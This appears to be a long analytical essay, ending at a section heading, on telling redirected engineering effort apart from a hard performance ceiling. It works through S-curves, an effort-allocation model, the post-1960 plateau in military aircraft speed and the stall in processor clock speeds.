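# Telling redirected engineering effort apart from a true performance ceiling

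## Why a flat performance trend has more than one explanation

A technology has reached a plateau when its headline metric, the performance figure outsiders judge it by, stops rising. This metric is top speed for aircraft and clock frequency for processors, and both climbed for decades before levelling off. Plateaus in different technologies look much the same on a chart, with a line that rises and then flattens.

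A flat performance trend can have at least three causes. The technology may have reached a performance ceiling, where further effort brings negligible gains or none unless the technology changes. It may have reached an economic limit, where gains are still possible but cost more than buyers will pay. Or the trend may reflect redirected effort, where the engineers who used to improve the metric moved to another goal while gains were still possible.

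The difference matters mostly for forecasting. A ceiling holds until someone develops a different technology, and an economic limit moves when prices change. Redirected effort can reverse as soon as a firm or government decides to improve the old metric again. People who forecast AI face the same question about pretraining, the first, general stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. If gains from pretraining slow down, the method could have reached its limit, or developers could have shifted their effort elsewhere.

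### How often progress stops and starts again

Flat stretches are common in performance trends. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven historical series, from the fuel efficiency of farm tractors to the record span of bridges. It lists 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years and ranging from 5 to 53. So these technologies spent nearly as much time flat as improving. The record height of structures did not change for 46 years after 1963, and the altitude record for crewed flight had stood since 1970 when the survey came out.

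Going by the dates in the list, at least 13 of the 18 plateaus gave way to renewed progress, but that number deserves some caution. Jeffrey Heninger, who compiled the survey, looked for visible bends in the data and did no statistical analysis. Two of the 18 are slowdowns in particle-accelerator energy during which progress never stopped. Many of the series also come from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology, which would tend to favour histories where a dramatic change followed a quiet spell. The survey shows that long plateaus often end, but it can't be used to estimate the odds that any particular one will.

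AI Impacts lists possible causes of the plateaus, including physical limits, regulation, changed prices (cheap fuel weakens the case for an efficient tractor) and the reallocation of research, as in the Second World War. The dates support the wartime explanation only in part. Six of the plateaus span 1943 to 1945, but only one, in the efficiency of steam power plants, had ended by 1948. The land speed record stayed flat until 1963 and the bridge record until 1982. The war may well have started these longer plateaus, but something else must have kept them going.

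Records depend on a few ambitious builders, so it helps to look also at products people could buy. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked the best performance of any product on sale each year for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. Its model, in which performance jumps and then stays flat until the next jump, predicted the most recent five years better than the smooth curves that forecasters normally use. The average wait between jumps ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.73 years for incandescent bulbs, so a flat decade would be startling for magnetic storage but unremarkable for bulbs.

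When Sood and colleagues compared forecasting models that used no explanatory variables, predicting no change for five years gave a smaller median error (0.24 on a logarithmic scale) than fitting an S-shaped curve (0.27). But they had no data on research spending, so their waits could be periods of failed effort or of hardly any effort.

### The S-curve and its horizontal axis

The standard explanation for slowing progress is the S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives* (Schilling and Esmundo, 2009) attributes the slow start to developers' poor understanding of the technology, which makes them spend a lot of effort on approaches that fail. Once they understand it better, they choose the work that brings the most improvement per unit of effort, and performance climbs quickly. Later the technology approaches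 its inherent limits, each further improvement takes more effort than the last, and the curve flattens.

Richard Foster popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He meant it as something to measure as well as a picture, and Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, mention his curves for artificial hearts, polymer chemicals and tyre cords. Foster plotted performance against effort, meaning the work or money developers had put in, rather than against time.

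When performance flattens against effort, further work is bringing smaller gains, but when it flattens against time, people may simply be working less. If effort holds steady from year to year, the two plots have the same shape. If it varies, Schilling and Esmundo warn, a plot against time can flatten much too early, or fail to flatten at all because rising budgets hide the falling returns. They also note that a standard assumption behind these curves is that design knowledge does not decay, so performance stays where it was if research halts. Under that assumption, a complete withdrawal of effort would produce a level line when plotted against time, as a hard ceiling would.

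Teaching materials often blur the distinction between effort and time. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve* labels the horizontal axis "effort" but adds that this could be time, investment or something similar. Time is easier to plot because anyone can look up a date, whereas firms rarely publish how many engineer-hours went into a performance figure. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare are more careful. They put effort on the axis, write "Physical limit?" with a question mark, and call the curve "not a magic forecasting tool".

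Developers seldom know the true performance limit in advance, and firms in the same industry disagree about it. In Clayton Christensen's history of disk drives, two firms went far past a density that a third had taken for the limit. Developers usually infer a limit partly from a flattening curve, so using that limit to explain the flattening is circular.

Even a proper effort axis shows only the amount of effort, not its direction. Gans and colleagues argue that a firm's S-curve partly reflects its own choices, above all how long it explores before exploiting what it already knows. They cite a laboratory experiment by Gustavo Manso and Florian Ederer in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Of the participants paid for profits throughout, 40% found the most profitable location, compared with 80% of those paid only for profits in the second half, whose early failures did not reduce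 their pay. Every participant faced the same problem with the same best answer, so incentives alone kept many of them from finding it.

Their industrial case is weaker than their experiment. Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, but Better Place built a business around swapping existing batteries while Tesla kept developing the battery. Better Place collapsed in 2013, having sold fewer than 1,500 cars, and poor demand explains the collapse about as well as a poor research strategy does. A comparison of two companies can't establish that strategy generally matters more than physics. The experiment does establish the smaller point that people can stop improving at a level the problem itself did not impose.

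### How a producer divides effort between two metrics

Engineers might stop working on a metric they could still improve. The simplest explanation is that they had more valuable work to do, and a little algebra makes this exact.

Suppose that a producer has a fixed amount of effort to divide between two metrics, say speed and fuel economy. Write e₁ and e₂ for the effort on each, m₁(e₁) and m₂(e₂) for the performance that results, and V₁ and V₂ for the value to the producer of one more unit of each. The gain from a little more effort is the slope of the performance curve, m′. The producer does best when

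V₁ · m₁′(e₁) = V₂ · m₂′(e₂).

The last hour of work on speed should add as much value as the last hour on economy. If the last hour on speed adds 3 and the last hour on economy adds 5, moving an hour from speed to economy gains 2. As more hours move, the return on economy falls and the return on speed rises, so moving hours keeps helping until the two returns are equal.

The condition gives several separate reasons for speed to stall:

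- Its returns fell (m₁′ went down), as they would near a ceiling.
- Buyers came to care less about it (V₁ went down).
- Fuel economy became easier to improve (m₂′ went up), perhaps because of an invention that has nothing to do with speed.
- Buyers came to care more about economy (V₂ went up).

Only the first of these explanations is about speed becoming harder to improve. In the other three, speed stalls even though work on it yields as much improvement as before.

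Computer monitors may be an example of the last reason. Makers of cathode-ray tubes competed mainly on resolution until flat liquid-crystal screens offered compactness as well. Sood and colleagues argue that when buyers start to want a new quality, makers of the old technology try to provide it too, and progress on the original measure slows. They don't test this mechanism directly, but they find that when more technologies compete in a market, each improves in smaller steps with longer waits, as one would expect if the same money and researchers were spread more thinly. The causation could also run the other way, with rivals entering because the established technology's progress has already begun to slow.

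Redirected effort and a performance ceiling are hard to tell apart because falling returns are themselves one of the best reasons to redirect effort. Suppose an engineering team notices that each gain in speed takes twice as much work as it used to, and moves to fuel economy. The team has both met a limit and redirected its effort, so arguing over which is the "real" explanation is fruitless. It is more useful to ask how much speed another unit of effort would have added when the team switched.

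The equation assumes diminishing returns on both metrics, but returns increase at the start of an S-curve. Splitting effort equally can then be the worst choice, and the producer does better by putting all of it into one metric. In that case, a small change in what buyers want can move the whole team from one metric to the other at once. Effort on a metric can therefore collapse suddenly even if the returns to that effort have not.

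### An invented example

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how two very different technologies can look alike from the outside. Let E be the cumulative effort put into a technology and m its headline metric.

Technology A has a ceiling at 100:

m = 100(1 − e^(−E/50)).

After 200 units of effort, the metric is 98.2. The developers spend another 20 units the next year, and the metric rises by about 0.6.

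Technology B has no ceiling, though its returns diminish:

m = 10√E.

Suppose a system's metric is 100 after 100 units of effort. The developers then move nearly everyone to another project and spend one unit of effort the next year, and the metric rises by about 0.5.

In the yearly figures alone, both technologies are near 100 and have practically stopped improving. But A gained about 0.03 per unit of effort, while B gained about 0.5, roughly sixteen times as much. If B's developers returned the following year and put in 20 units of effort, its metric would rise by 9.5. A can gain only 1.2 more points, no matter how much effort anyone puts in.

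One might hope that the earlier history would give the game away, since B's progress broke off suddenly while A's faded. It need not. If effort on B tapers in the right way, B can trace A's entire path:

| Year | Metric (A and B) | Gain that year | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 20 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 69.9 | 14.8 | 20 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 86.5 | 6.7 | 20 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 93.9 | 3.0 | 20 | 5.5 |
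| 9 | 97.3 | 1.3 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 98.8 | 0.6 | 20 | 1.2 |

No statistical treatment of the metric alone, however clever, could separate these two. The information isn't in that column.

Technology B can also illustrate an economic limit. Suppose buyers will pay the price of two units of effort for each extra point. Work on B is then profitable until a unit of effort adds only half a point, which happens at E = 100, so a sensible producer stops there, with the metric at 100. If buyers' willingness to pay doubles, the producer stops at E = 400, with the metric at 200. For A, the same doubling would raise the metric at the stopping point only from 75 to 87.5, and no price would raise it past 100. A producer of A would therefore normally stop for economic reasons well below the ceiling, so the existence of a ceiling does not show that it stopped progress.

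### Three tests

The trend line alone can't show which explanation is right, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. One source is builders or users who pursue the metric without the usual limits of price, running cost or practicality. Air forces and hobbyists do this to some degree, though nobody is wholly free of those limits. Another source is how much extra money, energy or research the next unit of performance takes. The third is whether work on a stalled metric resumes after prices, rules, rivals or available alternatives change.

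| Test | If there is a ceiling | If there is an economic limit | If effort was redirected | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did unconstrained actors keep raising the metric? | They stall at about the same level | They go higher, at prices ordinary buyers refuse | They go higher without extravagant cost | Perhaps nobody tried |
| What did each further gain cost? | Cost shoots up near one particular level | Cost passes what buyers will pay | Cost was still bearable when effort left | Costs rise under every explanation |
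| Did returned effort bring new gains? | Hardly any | Gains resume once buyers pay more or costs fall | Gains resume at something like the old rate | Knowledge from other fields may have arrived in the meantime |

Success by an unconstrained actor is much more informative than the absence of success. A single machine that goes well past the plateau with essentially the same technology shows that the plateau was not a ceiling. An unbroken record shows very little unless somebody seriously tried to break it, and for many metrics no one has a reason to try. The size of the improvement also matters, because even a small gain could count as a new record. In the invented example, an enthusiast who put in another 100 units of effort would gain 1.6 points on A but 41 on B.

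Marginal cost can rise even without a performance ceiling, so an increase alone doesn't show that there is one. Technology B has no ceiling, yet an additional point of performance takes about one unit of effort at E = 25 and about two at E = 100. For A, the figure is about 27 at E = 200 and is multiplied by e (roughly 2.7) with every further 50 units of effort. The useful evidence is how high the cost is and how steeply it rises, but interpreting it requires knowing what buyers would have paid. It also requires cost figures from after the slowdown, which are scarce in just the cases where the effort went elsewhere.

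The closest thing to an experiment is a case where engineers return to a metric they had stopped working on. But years have usually passed by then, and the engineers have better materials, computers and methods. Any gains may mean that the earlier work stopped too soon, or only that technology has improved since. The record for artificial light intensity in the AI Impacts survey is a clear case of the second. It did not change for 17 years from 1943. The laser then raised it by ten orders of magnitude over the next 16 years, but that gain is not evidence that older kinds of lamp could have been improved further.

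## Military and experimental aircraft after 1960

Aircraft speed suits the first test well because the builders of the fastest aircraft did not depend on ticket sales. An air force may accept huge fuel bills and a fleet of a few dozen aircraft if it considers the mission worth it. An experimental programme can even accept an aircraft that flies fast for only a few minutes. If the top speeds of these aircraft had levelled off at the same point as those of ordinary fighters, a performance ceiling would be the natural explanation.

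They went well past it. Since the 1960s, fighters have generally stayed below Mach 2.5, or two and a half times the speed of sound, according to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, an essay from about 1990. Several crewed aircraft have flown faster:

| Date | Aircraft | Speed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1956 | X-2 | Mach 3.2, about 2,100 mph | Experimental rocket aircraft |
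| May 1965 | YF-12A | 2,070 mph | Prototype jet interceptor |
| October 1967 | X-15 | Mach 6.7, about 4,520 mph | Experimental rocket aircraft |
| July 1976 | SR-71 | Mach 3.3, 2,193 mph | Jet reconnaissance aircraft |

We can learn little about fighters from the two rocket aircraft. A bomber took each one to altitude and dropped it, and a rocket carries its own oxygen, so it avoids the problem of feeding air to a jet engine at high speed. The X-2's pilot, Milburn Apt, died on the record flight after losing control in a turn.

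Lockheed's YF-12A and SR-71 are much better evidence. These closely related aircraft took off from runways on turbojets, and the SR-71 routinely flew at about Mach 3.2. Crewed jets could therefore exceed Mach 2.5, so fighters must have stayed below that speed for some other reason.

### What the speed record measured

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records for crewed aircraft that can take off under their own power, which excludes the X-2 and X-15. AI Impacts took the figures from Wikipedia without verifying them. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to 1955, and by 129 mph a year from 1955 to 1965. The second rate includes a single jump of 310 mph in March 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph. Without that jump, the average is still about 103 mph a year. From 1965 to 1976 the record rose by only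 11 mph a year, and it hasn't risen since.

Even the slow growth in record speeds after 1965 overstates how much faster aircraft became. The YF-12A reached its design speed of Mach 3.23 in January 1965, according to Landis's *Triplesonic Interceptors*, a US Air Force history. The SR-71's record eleven years later was Mach 3.3. Crewed jets had therefore practically stopped getting faster by early 1965, and the timing of the later record mostly reflects when someone chose to set one.

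The Air Force made the 1976 attempt to celebrate the US Bicentennial. According to *Absolute Blackbirds* (Rhodes, 2011), officers rejected a flight around the world and asked what they could do on a typical training sortie. The pilot, Eldon Joersz, had to fly a 25-kilometre course in both directions while staying within 150 feet of his assigned altitude. On the second run, one engine failed at Mach 3.3, and the aircraft left the course at Mach 3.2. The official speed is the average of both runs, including the one with the engine failure. Rhodes, writing for the manufacturer's magazine, adds that several crews flew faster outside official attempts.

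The record still stood forty years later, according to *Eldon Joersz* (2016) from the FAI, the international federation that ratifies aviation records, and no faster official mark has appeared since. The FAI's entry *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists a record from the same flight as "retired by changes of the sporting code", but that record was in a narrower class, for turbojet landplanes, and was retired because the rules changed rather than because anyone flew faster.

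### Why speed became expensive

Supersonic aircraft pay a penalty that slower aircraft escape. They create shock waves, which carry energy away much as a ship's bow wave does, and the resulting resistance is known as wave drag. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so

thrust needed = weight ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio).

If wave drag halves the lift-to-drag ratio, the engines must produce twice the thrust for the same weight. They then burn more fuel, and the extra fuel adds weight.

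In the mid-1950s the Air Force thought that the B-70, a bomber meant to replace the B-52, could fly supersonically for only about 1,000 nautical miles near its target. Even with that limited supersonic range, the early designs weighed up to 750,000 pounds, one and a half times as much as a B-52, and General Curtis LeMay rejected them.

Then Alfred Eggers and Clarence Syvertson, researchers at NASA's predecessor, found that a suitably shaped aircraft could get extra lift from its own shock wave, because the higher pressure behind the shock pushes up on the underside of the wing. North American Aviation used this idea to design a bomber that would cruise at Mach 3 for its whole mission. Hugh Dryden, who directed the agency, told Congress in 1958 that this would be little harder than the earlier plan. He had reason to praise his own researchers, but the design did win the competition. Work on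 speed was still producing large gains a year or two before the government cut the programme.

Heat is harder to design away. Air that comes to rest against the front of an aircraft gives up its energy of motion as heat. For air, this gives

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the outside air in kelvin, M is the Mach number and T₀ is the temperature of the stopped air. The heating depends on the square of the speed. At high altitude, with outside air at 217 K (−56 °C), the formula gives:

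| Mach number | Temperature of the stopped air |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | −28 °C |
| 2.0 | 117 °C |
| 2.5 | 215 °C |
| 3.2 | 388 °C |
| 4.0 | 638 °C |

Most of an aircraft's skin stays cooler than this, partly because it radiates heat away. Invention & Technology puts the SR-71's temperatures above 600 °F, or about 316 °C. Ordinary aluminium withstands the heat at Mach 2 but is far too weak at Mach 3.2, so designers who wanted that speed had to build nearly the whole aircraft from a different material. The B-70's designers chose stainless steel. Lockheed's Kelly Johnson, who led the SR-71 project, chose titanium because it is much lighter.

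Lockheed's early titanium samples were so brittle that they broke if they fell off a desk, and a drill bit wore out after 17 holes. Bolt heads snapped off when they got hot because cadmium plating on the workers' wrenches had reacted with the titanium. Spot-welded panels made in summer tended to fall apart, while those made in winter held. Lockheed traced the difference to chlorine left on the panels after washing, since the city added more of it to the water in summer. Switching to distilled water and different wrenches solved the weld and bolt problems.

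The engine inlets were more dangerous. At Mach 3 an inlet has to slow the incoming air sharply before it reaches the engine, and small disturbances could make the flow break down, which pilots called an "unstart". The engine lost most of its thrust and the aircraft swung violently to one side, which sometimes set off an unstart in the other engine. A faster control system largely solved the problem, but an unstart still spoiled Joersz's second run in 1976. Engineers overcame these severe difficulties with the methods and materials of the early 1960s.

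Fuel use is a better guide to the cost of extra speed than the SR-71's price, because Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s and any aircraft is expensive in such small numbers. Stillion (2015), in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, reports that the engine in most F-16 fighters produces about 17,000 pounds of thrust at full normal power and burns 12,000 pounds of fuel an hour. With the afterburner, which injects fuel behind the turbine, it produces 29,000 pounds of thrust and burns 55,000 pounds of fuel an hour. Each pound of thrust the afterburner adds therefore takes about five times as much fuel as a pound of ordinary thrust.

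Some newer fighters can cruise supersonically without an afterburner, but doing so shortens their range. An aircraft that can fight 800 nautical miles from base when it cruises at Mach 0.8 can fight only 600 miles away at Mach 1.8. Designers also have to fit larger engines, which need more fuel and a heavier structure to hold it, and the added weight requires still more thrust. Stillion, a former Air Force navigator at a defence policy institute, concludes that a supersonic aircraft ends up much larger and more expensive than a subsonic one that carries the same load over the same distance.

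### Why the customers stopped buying speed

Between 1957 and 1968 the government cancelled or cut its Mach 3 aircraft projects one after another, mainly because it thought it had better uses for the money. High costs alone don't explain the timing, since the Air Force knew about them when it ordered the aircraft.

Missiles were the main competitor. They could deliver nuclear weapons without a crew, and the Air Force's budget did not grow enough to pay for both missiles and advanced aircraft. In 1959 the White House cut the planned fleet of 62 B-70s to a single prototype. The next year a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane at about 70,000 feet, where the B-70 would have flown. In March 1961 President Kennedy confirmed the cut, calling the full programme unnecessary and economically unjustifiable given the coming missile force.

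The B-70 program was first cut before the U-2 incident, which is often blamed for its end. The incident was also weak evidence against fast aircraft, because the U-2 was subsonic. Its loss showed that altitude alone no longer offered protection, but not how well a missile would do against a target flying several times as fast at the same height.

The F-108, a Mach 3 interceptor that would have shared engines with the B-70, is an even clearer case of redirected effort. The Air Force cancelled it in September 1959. Lyons (1986), in *The Search for an Advanced Fighter*, reports the official explanation that the programme had met all its goals without technical difficulties, but money was short and priorities had changed. Intelligence had also found that the Soviet bomber threat it was meant to counter was not serious. The claim of no technical difficulties deserves a little suspicion, because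 an aircraft's worst problems tend to appear in flight and the F-108 had got no further than a mock-up.

The F-108's successor, Lockheed's YF-12A, did fly, and it carried the radar and missiles developed for the F-108. Landis records seven test firings, one of which failed. In the last, an aircraft at Mach 3.2 and 75,000 feet fired a missile that took off part of the tail of a drone flying at 500 feet. General Herbert Thatcher, who headed Air Defense Command, expected 93 production aircraft, designated F-12B, to protect the whole United States from Soviet bombers.

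Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought slower, cheaper interceptors would do. Congress disagreed and repeatedly voted money for the Mach 3 F-12B, but McNamara refused to spend it, and the programme ended in January 1968. The economic limit here depended on who controlled the budget as well as on the price.

McNamara also proposed scrapping the SR-71 tooling, much of which would have served for the F-12B. Johnson argued that destroying it would end any chance of an advanced interceptor or bomber based on the aircraft. By early 1970 workers had cut up the large jigs, and the metal sold for seven and a half cents a pound. A later customer would have had to pay for the tooling again, whereas analysts who use S-curves usually assume that technology stays where it was when research stops. Redirecting effort can thus make it more expensive to return to the old metric, even though no physical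 limit has changed.

Air Force designers meanwhile worked on other improvements. They designed the F-15 of the 1970s for manoeuvrability, which Lyons says earlier advanced fighters had given up for speed. The F-15 was the first aircraft whose engines produced more thrust than its weight. Bomber designers turned to aircraft that could fly low, beneath enemy radar, and later to stealth.

Top speeds fell in some fleets. According to Stillion, the US Navy's fastest fighter in 1963 could reach 1,210 knots, while its fastest in 2015 could reach about 1,050, or 13% less. A performance ceiling could explain why top speeds stopped rising, but not why they fell.

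### Did speed stop winning air battles?

If speed had remained decisive in combat, air forces that gave it up would probably have come back to it. Stillion investigated this with a database of 1,467 claimed victories over fixed-wing aircraft from 1965 to 2013. In the late 1960s, pilots scored most of their victories with guns, which required them to get close behind an enemy. By the 1990s, most victories came from missiles fired beyond visual range.

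Speed used to matter because it gave the target less time to notice an attack. Stillion calculates that a typical Second World War fighter approaching from behind took about 35 seconds to close from visual range to firing range, while an early jet took only 21. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, two Iraqi MiG-21s flew head-on towards four American F/A-18s at a combined speed of 1,200 knots. A radar aircraft warned the Americans when the MiGs were 15 nautical miles away, 45 seconds before they would meet, and the Americans shot down both within 20 seconds. Radar had more than made up for the warning time lost to supersonic flight.

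Stillion tabulates 33 American engagements with fixed-wing aircraft from that war. No US aircraft exceeded 650 knots, roughly the speed of sound, even when its target was flying at 700 or more. Supersonic flight also has a newer disadvantage, because it heats the aircraft and the air around it. He calculates that an infrared sensor can detect an aircraft flying at Mach 1 from about twice as far away as one flying at Mach 0.8.

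This is good evidence that American pilots won those fights without high speed, but it covers a narrow set of cases. The large database records aircraft types and weapons, while the speed figures come only from the 33 engagements, all in one war where the winning side had far more aircraft and excellent radar support. Pilots on an evenly matched side might have needed speed to escape. The coalition's one loss in air combat was an F/A-18 shot down by an Iraqi MiG-25, a type built for very high speed. One case proves little, but the table leaves out the other side's successes, including this one.

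Victory claims are unreliable too. In Korea, between December 1950 and July 1951, American pilots claimed to have shot down 45 Russian MiGs when 19 were lost, and Russian pilots claimed 37 American jets when 14 were lost. Stillion thinks the true number of victories in his own database is probably less than half the number claimed. The trend from guns to missiles could hold despite that much error if pilots exaggerated about equally with both.

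More seriously, a list of aircraft shot down can't include fights that never happened. It has no entry for a reconnaissance aircraft too fast to catch, like the SR-71, or for a bomber kept at home for fear of a fast interceptor, like the F-12B. The data therefore support the decision to build fighters for something other than speed, but they provide very little evidence about whether McNamara was right to reject a Mach 3 interceptor. Stillion himself notes that a faster aircraft's missiles still travel farther and that it can escape more easily after firing.

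### Had practical flight met a technical limit?

*Invention & Technology* describes Apt's Mach 3.2 as beyond "the limit of practical flight", and some military writers take a similar view of combat aircraft in general. McCabe (2015) argues in *The Limits of Tactical Aviation Technology* that a central reason combat aircraft have plateaued is that designers are near the limits of what is immediately and affordably available. He adds that crewed, air-breathing combat aircraft may be at or near the limits of what is technically feasible.

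McCabe suggests only as a possibility that aircraft have reached a performance ceiling, and his case rests on the lack of any obvious breakthrough for designers to pursue. But he also reports that the United States had faced no equal rival since the Soviet collapse, and that the Air Force had put much of its effort into electronics and remotely piloted aircraft. An air force that spends two decades on other work will probably make few breakthroughs in airframes and engines, whether or not any are possible.

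The engineering record of the 1950s contains better evidence of a performance limit. Republic Aviation claimed that its XF-103 interceptor would cruise above Mach 3, but Air Force evaluators calculated a sustained speed of just over Mach 2.5, and the project had serious difficulties before its cancellation in 1957. Lyons writes that a Mach 4.5 interceptor, the subject of an early study, seemed to be beyond the state of the art.

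The first of these judgements soon failed as a limit on jet interceptors in general, since the YF-12A flew at Mach 3.23 less than eight years after the XF-103's cancellation. Nobody has tested the second with a crewed aircraft. The heating formula makes it plausible that heating problems get much worse between Mach 3 and Mach 4.5, but it doesn't give a speed at which flight becomes impossible.

It is hard to defend the claim that fighters reached a technical ceiling at Mach 2.5. They could have been made faster, but only with much more fuel, more demanding materials and a shorter range, and the military had found more useful things to buy. The limit was partly economic and partly a result of redirected effort, and the history doesn't show how much each contributed. There is much less evidence on whether the SR-71's Mach 3.3 was a technical ceiling, because no later builder tried and failed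 to produce a faster crewed jet.

### Uncrewed aircraft and the possible return of the SR-71

Uncrewed aircraft have flown much faster. Lockheed's X-7, a test vehicle from the 1950s, reached Mach 4.31. In November 2004, NASA's X-43A flew at 6,755 mph, about three times the SR-71's record. It used a scramjet, a jet engine in which the air stays supersonic all the way through. Flight above Mach 5 is called hypersonic.

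The X-43A used oxygen from the air, as the SR-71 did, so its speed shows that air-breathing flight in general has no limit near Mach 3. But the X-43A had no pilot and was carried aloft by another aircraft, while Joersz's SR-71 carried a crew, took off from a runway and landed again. Calling both speeds "top speed" obscures most of what made the SR-71 difficult to build. They should be tracked under separate headline metrics, although the X-43A's engine could one day contribute to a crewed aircraft.

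Some of the engineering effort went into hypersonic research. In 2015, McCabe described an American programme that would start with missiles, aim for a larger, reusable uncrewed vehicle around 2030, and perhaps reach a crewed one by 2040. The military still wanted speed, but first in missiles, which don't have to return from a flight.

There are also signs of new interest in the SR-71. In *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report that the airframe could exceed its known top speed and that NASA may have good reason to try new engines. Two weeks earlier, Trevithick (2026) reported in *An SR-71 Blackbird Has Vanished* that one of the surviving aircraft was missing, after NASA's head teased a new experimental aircraft with an image that recalled the Blackbird. These reports are suggestive, but they do not confirm a flight programme.

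In the 1990s, NASA propulsion engineer Tim Conners calculated that a modified SR-71 could reach about 4,280 km/h, according to *Enquanto avião comercial voa a 800 km/h, NASA indica que SR-71 poderia*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado. That is about 21% above the record and close to Mach 4, where the formula above gives a temperature of 638 °C. We can't tell from a calculation whether the inlets and structure would survive. If such an aircraft reached that speed, it would show that Mach 3.3 was not a ceiling for crewed jets. But because it would have new engines, it wouldn't show how much faster the original designers could have gone.

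### What an unchallenged record can prove

An unbroken record is stronger evidence of a performance ceiling if somebody seriously tried to break it. Let p be the chance that somebody made a serious attempt during a given period, and q the chance that the attempt would succeed if there were no ceiling. The record survives with probability 1 − pq if there is no ceiling, and with probability 1 if there is one.

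Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt on the record would have a probability q of 0.8 of succeeding if there were no ceiling. If an attempt was certain, the record is five times as likely to survive with a ceiling as without one (1 against 0.2), so its survival would be substantial evidence of a ceiling. If the chance of an attempt was only one in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.09 (1 against 0.92), and survival is very weak evidence. The SR-71's record looks much more like the second case. The Air Force set it on an adapted training flight and then moved on to other goals, and no rival is known to have seriously tried to beat it.

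Lockheed's Mach 3 aircraft flew before President Johnson announced their existence in 1964, so a government could have built something faster without claiming a record. The official figure would then understate what crewed jets can do. A government could also have tried and failed in secret, which would be real evidence of a limit. Even with these possibilities, fifty years without a known attempt to beat the official record provide scarcely more evidence of a ceiling than five would.

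## Overclockers and the limits of processor clock speed

A processor works in step with a clock, an electrical signal that switches on and off at a fixed rate. At 3 GHz the signal completes three billion cycles a second, and the processor advances its calculations by one small step in each. For decades buyers compared computers by clock speed. The clock speed of Intel's PC chips rose about 30% a year, from 5 MHz in 1979 to up to 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and then stopped rising.

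Overclockers, the hobbyists and sponsored teams who run chips faster than the manufacturer intends, kept pursuing higher clock speeds, with little regard for electricity, noise or the life of the chip. Unlike the air forces that ordered Mach 3 aircraft, they can't commission a new design. They can only push chips designed for ordinary buyers, which limits what we can conclude from their records.

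### How smaller transistors made faster clocks

Chipmakers got most of their extra speed by shrinking transistors, the switches that make up a processor. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to do this without overheating the chip. If engineers reduce all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, it switches faster and uses less power, and the power per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

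The table shows a typical generation, in which every length shrinks to about 0.7 times its old value. The right-hand column shows what happens if the voltage can't fall.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

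By the mid-2000s the industry had moved into the right-hand column, because of leakage current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. Fast switching needs a supply voltage well above the threshold, so engineers who wanted to keep lowering the supply had to lower the threshold too. The leakage then grows exponentially:

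leakage ∝ 10^(−V_th/S),

where V_th is the threshold voltage and S is the reduction in threshold that multiplies the leakage by ten. At room temperature, S can't be less than about 0.06 volts in a conventional transistor, and in practice it was often closer to 0.1. Cutting the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would then multiply the leakage by about a hundred. The insulation under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick, so current escaped through that as well. The supply voltage got stuck at around one volt.

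Forecasters had counted on voltage falling. Around 2000, AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that the Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, at about 0.85 volts. The chip that holds the speed record in 2026 ran at 1.348 volts, according to Wccftech's *Intel Core i9-14900KF Achieves 9.2 GHz, The Fastest CPU Frequency Ever Recorded*. That article gets the coolant wrong, so its voltage figure deserves some caution. Energy per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so each switch takes about 2.5 times as much energy at 1.348 volts as at 0.85.

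### Two slow cores or one fast one

The power that a chip spends on switching is roughly

P ≈ αCV²f,

where α is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical cycle, C is their capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise them by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. If V could stay the same, 20% more clock would cost 20% more power. But near the top of a chip's range, transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power grows as f³, and 20% more clock takes 1.2³ = 1.73 times the power, or 73% more.

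By the same rule, lowering the clock speed cuts power by a larger proportion than it cuts speed. A core, the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions, uses about half as much power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) at 80% of its full clock speed. Two cores at 80% together use about as much power as one at full speed, and can do up to 1.6 times the work.

They only manage this if the work can be split between them. If a fraction p can be split and the rest has to run on one core, the job takes

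(1 − p)/0.8 + p/1.6

of the time that the single fast core would need. That is less than 1 only when p is above 0.4, so for a program with less parallel work than that, the two slower cores are actually worse. Much of the PC software of 2004 was probably on the wrong side of this line, and a switch to more cores therefore asked a lot of programmers.

The cubic rule is an approximation. It leaves out leakage and fails at low speeds, where the voltage can't fall any further, but it indicates the rough scale of the problem. Intel rated its 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 at 115 watts. By this rule, running the same chip at 10 GHz would take about 18 times as much power, or some 2,100 watts.

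### Intel forecasts 10 GHz and changes course

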